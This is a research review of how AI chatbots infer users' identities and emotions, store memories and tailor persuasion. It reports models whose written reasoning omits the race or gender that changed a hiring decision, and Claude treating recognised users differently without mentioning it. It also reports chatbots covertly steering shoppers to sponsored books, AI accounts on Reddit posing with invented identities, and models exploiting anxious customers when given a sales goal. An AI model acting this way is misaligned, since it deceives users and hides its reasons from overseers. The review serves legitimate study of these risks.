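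Cues that the user was Black or a child significantly changed the recommendations of all five models tested, which were fairly small. Cues that the user was white had no significant effect on any model's recommendations, possibly because the models already assume a white user unless something suggests otherwise. Holmov and colleagues similarly found that their models' default user was male, European and on a middle income.

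Yan and colleagues then compared the activations from the two conversations in each pair. The further apart the activations were, the more the recommendations usually differed, with a correlation of up to 0.87. The correlation was weak for cues that hardly changed which films the model recommended. In the three smaller models, removing the activation direction associated with a cue could reduce its effect, and often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics. That instruction sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped.

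Recommending different films to a child is usually a good idea, but recommending different films to someone because they celebrate Kwanzaa assumes that their race determines their taste. Both adjustments come from the same process, so switching it off entirely would also remove the ones most people want.

### Dialect and job applications

The stakes are higher when a model judges someone. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models the same short texts in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with consistent grammatical rules of its own. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text. Changing only the dialect had a large effect:

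| Question | Change in "yes" answers for the dialect version | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 percentage points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |

The first row of the table could simply reflect how employers see an informal tone, but the models also made inferences about the writer's education and intelligence. The exact sizes of the differences are less certain, because the figures come from only 15 pairs of texts and Törnberg added dialect features to them systematically. Real writers may use fewer of these features.

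When Törnberg changed only a person's name, all 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected a bias that auditors can easily find by swapping names, while leaving the less visible bias against dialect in place. An employer who tests a system only with names could conclude that it is fair, or even favors minorities, when it gives applicants lower ratings for how they write.

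Dialect can also have mixed effects on the answers a user receives. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small models to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender. Instructions in African American or Singaporean English reduced refusals to nearly zero, while saying "I'm Black" in standard English increased them. Answers to the dialect instructions were also less sanitised and had more negative content, especially on politics and religion. The researchers tested each dialect with only one sentence of instructions, written with a model's help, so the result may depend on that wording.

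Hiring systems can infer race from facts as well as writing style. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés and told them not to discriminate. The instructions worked in a simple test, but when the researchers added details about the employer, such as its name and a description of its culture, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points.

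In another test, the researchers used anonymous résumés that differed only in the alumni group listed, which was from either a historically Black university or a mostly white one. Open models favoured the candidates from the Black universities. Removing directions associated with race, which the researchers had found using different texts, greatly reduced the gap. This suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race, and not only to the universities' reputations. So deleting an applicant's name may not hide their race from a model.

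The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A recruiter reading any one of these explanations would have seen only ordinary reasons for the decision.

A model's reasoning can also fail to mention how the user's identity affects its behaviour. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the name, email address and profession of one of 280 people in each trial. Claude treated well-known AI figures slightly differently from ordinary users. For example, it reported 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had said. The effect was much larger for some people. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious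 when the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character, and 14 points more likely when the user was identified as the linguist Emily Bender. Its reasoning mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of trials.

The researchers supplied these identities, so the experiment does not measure what happens when a model infers who someone is from their writing style. The changes were not obviously harmful, but a company that tests its model only with made-up users could miss behaviour that real people trigger.

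### How a stored memory works

The model's internal guess lasts only for the conversation unless something saves it. In ChatGPT, the model can save short notes with a tool named "bio". If the tired parent from earlier mentions early shifts, the model might save "User works early shifts and has a young child". In a later conversation, the software gives the model such notes along with the new message. The model itself has not changed, but it has information that the user didn't type that day.

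Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, keeps memories in text files. Zhong and colleagues describe an index file of short entries that can point to more detailed files. The version they tested also gave the model the account's email address when a user had logged in with an Anthropic account.

A stored note can affect later notes as well as later answers. If ChatGPT wrongly records that an aunt who babysits has a child, it may interpret her next question about school holidays as a parent's question and save another false note.

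### What ChatGPT had saved about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT records of 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested copies of their own data and given them to the researchers. The records contained 2,050 memory entries, which belonged to 65 of the users.

| Finding | Reported figure | How the researchers measured it |
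|---|---|---|
| Entries created without a detected request | 96% | Searched the user's message for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget" |
| Entries with personal data | 28% | Had GPT-4o apply the definitions in EU law |
| Entries with psychological information | 52% | Had GPT-4o look for seven kinds of mental state |
| Grounding in what users had said | 84% | Measured how many of an entry's words appear in the user's full history |

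The keyword search would miss a request like "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". The search terms given in the paper are also English, although 48 of the 80 users lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But the search found 84 requests, and even if the true number were five times higher, about 80% of the entries would still be ones that users hadn't asked for.

The 28% figure for personal data is rougher. Two researchers labelled 100 notes by hand and agreed with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. EU law also defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, so a lawyer might count almost every note attached to a named account. The figure is better read as the share of notes that GPT-4o found plainly personal, such as those containing a name.

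More worryingly, about 7% of the entries contained data that EU law protects most strictly, mostly health data. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT was not supposed to save such information unless the user asked. Even if all 84 detected requests had concerned such data, about 60 sensitive entries would still have been saved without a detected request.

The main problem with the label "psychological information" is that it is very broad. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own 93% of the time, but nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Only about 7% of all entries recorded an emotion. The researchers' examples include a user who felt lonely despite having friends and another who said their hair looked like a basket of bananas. *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the 96%,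 28% and 52% from a news report without these qualifications. The post also raises the problem that a chatbot may profile the people its users talk about, which the percentages don't cover.

The 84% overlap makes the memories seem more accurate than the measurement can show. A long chat history contains most common words, so many of an entry's words will appear in it by chance. The history also included earlier memories that ChatGPT had written. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

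In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's history. It classified 77% of the entries as stating or paraphrasing something the user had said, 14% as following logically from it, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The last two groups total about 185 entries. Some of these may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. Others were guesses, as when someone asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". That guess is probably right and certainly harmless, but a similar guess based on a question about antidepressants might be wrong and harmful.

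### What companies keep now

ChatGPT no longer depends on a list of saved notes. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI let the chatbot draw on past conversations in April 2025, using a background process called "dreaming" that picks out useful information. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a new memory system that builds on this process. The figures from Dash and colleagues describe individually saved notes, so they don't directly apply to a system that gathers information from whole conversations. If anything, a background process gives the user less say over each item.

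OpenAI has described the older notes in two conflicting ways. Its help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says they are details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. Another OpenAI page, which Dash and colleagues quote, says that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. The researchers' data fit this second description much better.

Users can now read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. AI Toolbox's guide *How to manage ChatGPT memory 2026*, which its publisher last checked against OpenAI's pages in September 2026, says users can also mark a subject as something not to mention again, see the sources behind a personalised reply, delete everything or turn memory off. Some accounts may lack some of these options. Some users preferred the older notes. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one person says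 they had used the notes to configure the chatbot and found the change disruptive.

Deleting one fact can take several steps. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared the information, then remove it from any other chats, files and connected apps that contain it. Someone who deletes only the chat may leave behind a memory saved from it. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

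OpenAI's original announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, said that temporary chats would not use memory. AI Toolbox reports that they still don't create memories but can now use existing ones, unless the user chooses an "Unpersonalized" option before the first message.

Turning off memory does not by itself keep a conversation out of training, which has a separate setting. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left that setting on. By default, it does not do this with business and education accounts.

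Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude also have memory features. AI companies differ in their approach to advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant, except those about subjects such as health, religion and politics, to choose the posts and advertisements they see. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT matched to the current conversation, and promised not to share conversations with advertisers. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would remain free of advertising.

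An advertiser can learn about the people who respond to its ads even if a chatbot company keeps a promise not to share conversations. Suppose a lender could pay to show ads beside conversations about running out of money before payday. It would never see the conversations, but it would know that anyone who clicked had probably been discussing money trouble.

### What users gain

Memory saves people from repeating themselves. Someone with a nut allergy doesn't have to mention it every time they ask for a recipe, and a person with a long illness doesn't have to retell its history. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Windows Report, ChatGPT's score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, and its score for following users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These scores do not measure whether users were better off, and the second still leaves considerable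 room for error, so it is safer for a user with a serious allergy to keep mentioning it.

The benefits are clearest when the user has stated a fact and wants the chatbot to use it, and weaker when the chatbot has guessed. For example, if a user states a budget, the chatbot can remember it and suggest cheaper flights, and the user knows why. But if the chatbot infers from the user's spelling that they are poor and leaves out direct flights, it does something the user didn't ask for and has no reason to suspect.

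### What a memory list leaves out

According to AI Toolbox, OpenAI says the summary on ChatGPT's memory page does not necessarily include every detail or source that memory can use. A user who finds nothing about their health on that page therefore cannot safely conclude that ChatGPT has no information about it.

A complete list of the facts a chatbot has stored would still leave out what the model infers from them. The list might include "asks for gluten-free recipes" and "often has stomach aches" but not coeliac disease, yet the model could combine the two facts each time it answers. With memory turned off, the model can still make new guesses from the wording of each message. Asking the chatbot what it has inferred is also unreliable, since Karvonen and Marks found that a model's explanation can omit the trait that changed its decision.

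Someone who watches what the system does may still be able to detect its guesses. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) introduces UMPeek, a method that uses an AI agent's choices to infer what the agent has retained about its user, without access to its records. As with the hotel requests in the InferPriv tests, one choice can have several explanations, so UMPeek uses follow-up questions to distinguish between them. It recovered user information in tests on four benchmarks and a complete personal agent. Defences that made the choices less revealing could also make the agent less useful to its owner.

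## Whether tailoring to a profile makes AI more persuasive

A company that knows a user's age, politics and personality can give that information to a chatbot and tell it to choose arguments that suit the user. Tailoring makes the chatbot more persuasive only if the tailored message persuades people more than the best general message the same model can write. If it doesn't, profiles still threaten privacy but add little to anyone's power to persuade.

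### What to compare a tailored message with

Suppose people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. Those who read nothing average 50, those who read a general message by an AI average 58, and those who read a tailored one average 59. The tailored message has raised support by nine points, but eight of them come from reading a well-written argument of any kind:

effect of the tailored message (9) = effect of the general message (8) + gain from tailoring (1)

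An experiment that compares a tailored message only with no message measures the effect of the whole message, including whatever a generic version would have achieved. Comparing AI with a human opponent doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring either, because the AI may win by knowing more facts or writing faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Beating a champion shows that AI is persuasive, but not that a profile makes it more so.

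Some experiments use a mismatched message as the control, such as an advertisement for introverts shown to an extravert. The matched message may then persuade more people only because the mismatched one puts them off.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes how studies can mislead when they lack a control group given untailored answers. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which chatbots tailored their answers to people's political preferences, and a later analysis found personalisation to be the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, they added a group given untailored answers and found no significant difference. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, every persuasive conversation was tailored, so the result cannot show how much the tailoring contributed.

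### Advertisements matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that tailoring makes AI more persuasive. It reports seven small studies of 1,788 people, using early versions of ChatGPT and questionnaires on personality, morals or politics. Of the 33 tests, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Extraverts, for example, tended to prefer an iPhone advertisement written for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" to one written for someone reserved and quiet. The preference persisted when the researchers told people that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities.

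Most of these tests compared matched messages with mismatched ones, and only the last study used general advertisements. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement based on their most extreme trait. People who saw the tailored version first said they would pay $117 more for a weekend in Rome than people who saw a general version first. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions, the gap was $58. For a pair of Nike sneakers, the difference was not significant in either comparison.

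The general advertisements may have been easy to beat, because the model was asked only for a short advertisement for a weekend in Rome and was not told to make it as persuasive as possible. The published example is shorter than the three tailored ones printed beside it and ends in a row of hashtags. The study also involved no actual purchases. In another study, each person saw a single phone advertisement. Matching the advertisement to their extraversion improved their rating of it but had no significant effect on what they said they would pay for the phone.

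*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched readers' openness, as measured by a questionnaire. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) later found that warnings did not remove this advantage.

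### Political messages matched to demographics

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested tailoring more strictly in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They asked 8,587 Americans about themselves, including their age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a 200-word argument based on between one and nine of their answers. Other participants got an argument tailored to a false profile, a general argument, or no argument. GPT-4 was instructed to make both the general and tailored arguments as persuasive as it could, and to hide the tailoring in the tailored ones.

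The table gives the increase in agreement, in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing.

| Issue | Tailored to true profile | Tailored to false profile | General message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

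The average difference between the tailored and general messages could easily have been due to chance. On China and NATO, the general message did significantly better. The NATO row also shows why mismatched messages make a poor control. A researcher who compared only the messages based on true and false profiles would have reported that tailoring gained almost five points and missed that the general message beat both.

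Messages based on nine facts about the reader worked no better than those based on one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. Alternatively, GPT-4's messages may have relied on crude stereotypes of what, say, young Democrats believe, which put real young Democrats off.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had worked on the personality advertisements, warned against treating this result as proof that AI cannot make tailoring work. According to Yazan and colleagues, Teeny and Matz argue that fitting a message to someone's age or sex will not make it more persuasive if that person cares little about either, and that personality and moral values are better targets. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that the result was not conclusive. They had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and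 they expected later work to find some advantage from tailoring.

### Debates with a profiled opponent

A conversation gives a persuader more chances to use a profile than a single message does. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate subjects such as school uniforms for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's sex, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, taken from a survey.

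The headline result is that debating GPT-4 with a profile raised the odds of moving towards the opponent's view by 81.2%, compared with debating a human who had no profile. The researchers also express this as GPT-4 winning 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive (1.812 / 2.812). But GPT-4 without a profile also did better than the humans, by 21.9%, although that difference was not significant. The gain from the profile is therefore the ratio of the two:

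1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

That is an estimated increase in the odds of about 49%. The P-value is 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval calculated from it runs from about 2% to about 117%, so the true increase could be almost nothing or very large.

The experiment reveals little about how the profile helped. Measures of writing style, such as analytical language and emotional tone, were similar with and without it. Salvi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 chose different arguments for different people. Human debaters given the same facts did no better than those without them, though they had only minutes to work out how to use them.

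### What moves political opinions

The largest study is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

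The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They put a participant's initial rating and written reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such details, or used a second model that had seen the profile to pick the most promising reply. The second and third methods also used facts such as age, education, party and trust in AI. Across all three, personal data added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no single method added more than one point. Other changes did much more:

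| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Picking replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power (estimate) | 1.59 |
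| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |

The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for less than a twentieth of the effect. The number of factual claims was a much better predictor of how far people moved. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so a profile was worth roughly one and a half more claims. Many of the claims were false, however. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For these users, hearing many plausible but unreliable claims was a bigger risk than hearing a message tailored to their profile.

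The 0.43 points measure how much a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the participant. Even without personal data, each chatbot could respond to what the participant typed, such as a worry about rent. The experiment shows that data collected beforehand added little, but it doesn't show that adapting to a person during the conversation is useless.

### Why the conclusions differ

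Studies disagree partly because they use different controls. The 81.2% figure compares a human with an AI that had a profile, and most of the personality tests compare matched messages with mismatched ones. Studies that compare tailored messages with a general message from the same model give smaller estimates that are closer together, though they don't all agree. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also made that comparison, on controversial American issues, and found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive.

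The studies also differ in size. Only about 300 people took part in the comparison of GPT-4 with and without a profile, and a similar number took part in the comparison of tailored and general advertisements. When the true effect is small, a study of that size usually finds a statistically significant result only if chance has exaggerated the effect. The British experiments were large enough to measure an effect of half a point.

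The subject probably matters as well. An advertisement for Rome can appeal to one reader with nightlife and to another with museums. There is less to vary in a case for NATO, and its strongest arguments may be the same for everyone. Length may also have mattered in the debates, where GPT-4 was instructed to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It had no room for many facts, so choosing the right argument for the listener may have made more of a difference.

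The studies also measured different things, and people can like a message without acting on it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations to charity. Results from simulated people can also differ from those from real people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which simulations predicted that personalised chatbots would make people behave in greener ways, but real participants who talked to one behaved no differently from those who talked to an untailored chatbot.

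All of these models are old now. Newer ones may be better at using a profile, but they may also write better general messages, so it is hard to predict whether the gap will grow.

### Tailoring that people can see

Commercial assistants often tailor an explanation openly, for instance by comparing a mortgage to something from the user's job. Yazan and colleagues tested whether this makes advice more persuasive. They told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant built on GPT-5.4 argued that the experts were exaggerating. The assistant had the same list of arguments for everyone, but it told half of the participants that it would explain them in terms of their work, studies or hobbies. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis.

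The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. Tailoring alone made the assistant about seven points less effective, on a scale of 0 to 100, at lowering confidence in the experts, and warmth alone had a similar effect. The assistant that was both warm and tailored did about as well as the neutral, untailored one.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the personal references may have revealed an intention to persuade, or diluted the arguments with analogies unrelated to floods. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer and easier to read. When the researchers accounted for both differences, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant, so the seven points may not be due to the tailoring itself. We can also infer little from this result about hidden tailoring, in which a model picks arguments to suit the user without mentioning it.

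People's decisions did not depend only on their confidence in the experts. Of those who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the chat, with no detectable difference between the four assistants. No group read the same arguments without an assistant, so it is unclear how much of this was due to talking to an AI. But many people changed their decision without any tailoring.

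### A chatbot that sells books

Selling is the most obvious commercial use of a profile. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American readers choose an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books each person saw, so someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

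| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

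The neutral chatbot was not significantly better than the search page at selling sponsored books, so conversation alone had little effect. Sales of these books rose substantially when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade users.

Tailoring's contribution is less clear. The chatbots had no stored profile, but they often linked a sponsored book to tastes the reader had just described. This is tailoring, but only to facts the reader had volunteered for the purpose. The researchers did not randomly vary the tailoring, so they could only check whether conversations with more of it sold more sponsored books. A chatbot that always made such links for sponsored books and never for others would be expected to sell about 12 percentage points more sponsored books than one that treated all books alike.

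Disparaging the alternatives was a stronger predictor. Adding warnings and doubts only to the other books was associated with an increase of about 21 points, and describing only those books in a flat, minimal way with an increase of about 19. These are correlations, so readers who were easy to persuade might also have prompted the chatbot to use more of these tactics. Still, they suggest that a dishonest shopping assistant can steer customers without knowing much about them, by being unenthusiastic about everything it isn't paid to sell.

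There is only weak evidence that the readers were happy with their choices. They could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in each of the persuasion groups. However, most people in every group had taken the dollar even before the sponsorship was revealed. The stakes were also much lower than in a decision such as taking out a loan.

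### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In all of these experiments, people knew they were taking part in research and supplied their own details. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried something closer to real covert influence. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to anyone who succeeds.

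*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's sex, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another language model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third version was trained on comments that had earned deltas.

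For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and it was posted from an account that looked human, after a delay of typically about 15 minutes. The Decoder reported a total of 1,783 comments. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that nobody later deleted.

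The personalised version earned a delta 18.0% of the time, the generic one 16.8%, the version trained on successful comments 9.0%, and ordinary human comments 2.7%. The personalised version led the generic one by only 1.2 percentage points, though news coverage stressed that it had done best. If the three AI groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −7 to +10 points. Reliably detecting a true gain of 1.2 points would take about 16,000 posts in each group. The experiment therefore can't show that inferring people's traits helped, or rule out a useful gain.

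The comparison with humans is more striking but less fair. The 2.7% covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote one quick sentence, while each AI reply was chosen from 16 candidates. Unlike honest humans, the AI accounts could also invent personal experiences, which can be persuasive. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, they claimed at various times to be a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

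None of the posters had agreed to be profiled or experimented on. The forum's moderators revealed the study in April 2025, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the reaction. The researchers, who asked to remain anonymous, apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it and that telling people would have made the study impossible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people.

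The moderators noted that they often help researchers who ask first, and that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on members. That method avoids deceiving anyone, but it cannot show whether a poster would have changed their mind.

The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first it declined to stop publication, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and the findings important. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university then said the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study.

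### Profiles from surveys and profiles from writing

A real profiler would have to infer a person's traits from their writing, use the guesses to tailor a message, and then change the person's mind. Of the experiments described here, only the Zurich one tested this whole chain:

| Experiment | Where the profile came from | Tailored compared with untailored AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for Rome and sneakers | Personality questionnaire | Better for Rome, no clear difference for sneakers |
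| 200-word political messages | Survey | No clear difference on average |
| Ten-minute debates | Survey | Better, but only just significant |
| British political conversations | Survey, including written reasons for an opinion | 0.43 points better |
| Advice on a flood barrier | Survey | Worse when neutral, no clear difference when warm |
| Replies on Reddit | Inferred from posts and comments | No clear difference |

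The distinction matters because inferred profiles contain mistakes. Matz and colleagues checked their personality scores by giving the same people the questionnaire again six to nine months later, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88. Language models' guesses from Facebook posts had an average correlation of only 0.29 with questionnaire scores.

Wrong guesses can do more than waste effort. Suppose that tailoring to a correct guess gains g points over a general message, that tailoring to a wrong one loses h points, and that a share p of guesses are correct. Then

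average gain = p × g − (1 − p) × h

If a correct guess gains one point and a wrong one loses two, tailoring helps only when more than two thirds of guesses are correct. At 59%, about the rate for the guesses from Facebook posts, tailoring would lose about a quarter of a point on average, so the persuader would do better to ignore the profile. At 90%, which is realistic for sex or place of birth, it would gain 0.7 points. The one-point gain and two-point loss are invented, but the results for true and false profiles in the NATO test suggest that a wrong profile can make a message less persuasive.

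Surveys may also understate what writing can offer. The Zurich system read up to 100 posts and comments and reduced them to five demographic facts. It discarded what the person worried about, which arguments they had found convincing before, and what they knew about the subject. A chatbot with months of someone's conversations could use all of this. None of the six experiments tested a profile that detailed, so their small effects may not hold for one.

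### Small averages, large numbers and susceptible people

A persuader with millions of targets might want even a half-point gain. If a tailored advertisement raised sales from 2% to 2.1% of the people who saw it, a company that reached ten million people would make 10,000 more sales. Hiring people to write ten million advertisements would cost far more than those sales were worth, while a language model can write them for very little. Matz and colleagues make a similar argument, pointing out that people see hundreds of advertisements a day.

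The argument is sound for selling, where small gains add up to money, but it is a weaker reason to fear profiling in politics. General messages reach millions just as easily, and in the British experiments they accounted for nearly all of the effect. A gain of 0.43 points on a scale of agreement also doesn't mean winning over 0.43% of voters, because someone who moves from 40 to 40.43 will probably vote as before. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants had kept only about 40% of their change in opinion.

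An average can also hide a minority who are much easier to influence. If tailoring moved 5% of people by 8.6 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would still be 0.43. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages worked significantly better on people aged 46 or older, but found no such difference by sex, education, party, political engagement or religion. With six independent checks, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so the age result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. They also cite earlier research in which political messages moved different kinds of people by similar amounts, which is evidence against a large hidden minority, at least for politics.

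These experiments provide little evidence about how much a profile helps someone who wants to exploit a weakness. They tailored messages about school uniforms, NATO and weekends in Rome to people's backgrounds and personalities. But people may be susceptible because of debt, loneliness or a sleepless night, which a demographic survey would miss. None of the experiments tested, for example, offering an expensive loan to a tired parent who was short of money.

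## Detecting and exploiting emotional states

Someone trying to exploit a person may find their current emotional state more useful than their usual personality. For example, a parent who messages a chatbot at three in the morning may be a careful person having a bad night. A personality questionnaire from last month would show that the parent is careful, but someone selling an expensive loan would rather know about the bad night.

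### Reading a mood from a conversation

Psychologists call a passing condition, such as tonight's panic, a state, and a lasting tendency, such as being an anxious person, a trait. A single message shows the two added together:

distress today = the person's usual level + today's departure from it

Many people say how they feel. Others reveal it through what they write about, such as a funeral or a lost job, or through how they write, such as using capital letters, swearing or sending unusually short replies. Anger often shows in one message, while dependence on the chatbot usually takes weeks to show, for example when someone starts asking it about every decision and mentions friends less and less. A language model can respond to all these signs without a separate emotion detector.

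Knowing how a person usually writes makes their emotional state much easier to detect. Suppose one user normally writes two negative words per hundred, give or take one, but tonight writes five, an increase of three times their usual variation. Another user always writes about five. A stranger with one message from each can't tell them apart, but a chatbot that keeps old conversations can. A chatbot with memory can also mistake a temporary state for a lasting trait. A note such as "User is lonely", saved after a bad week, looks just as true a year later.

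How easily someone gives in to pressure may also depend partly on their state at the time. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance with a chatbot varied with its use of authority and urgency, even when tasks were comparable, and concluded that vulnerability is not necessarily a fixed trait. Some of the effects lasted at least a week.

It is unclear how accurately current models recognise unstated distress. In the video-diary research, models' ratings agreed with how people said they felt that day, but the researchers had asked them to discuss the day's most significant event. A grieving person's request for a pancake recipe contains much less evidence of how they feel. A proper test would compare the model's guess with the writer's own report at that moment, since another reader's opinion only shows how the message comes across. None of the experiments below did this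 for ordinary chats. Exploitation doesn't require great accuracy, though, because many users state their distress and a seller loses almost nothing by making a badly timed pitch.

### When a business sets the goal

The most direct way to turn detection into exploitation is an instruction in the system prompt. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 models respond to such an instruction. In the paper's main example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight budget as the reason.

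The researchers built 540 such choices and first asked each model which option it preferred. They then made the other option the business's goal, so that any shift towards it came from the instruction. Each customer message also had a twin that stated the opposite, such as feeling calm instead of anxious. A reply counted as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason to take the option, decide at once or stop asking other people. The measure of targeting was

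targeting = (rise in exploitative replies to anxious customers) − (rise in exploitative replies to calm customers)

If the goal raised the rate by 28 percentage points for anxious customers and 18 for calm ones, the effect of targeting anxious customers would be the 10-point difference. Subtracting the increase for calm customers separates targeting from general sales pressure, since a model can also exploit calm customers by telling them they are in a good position to decide now.

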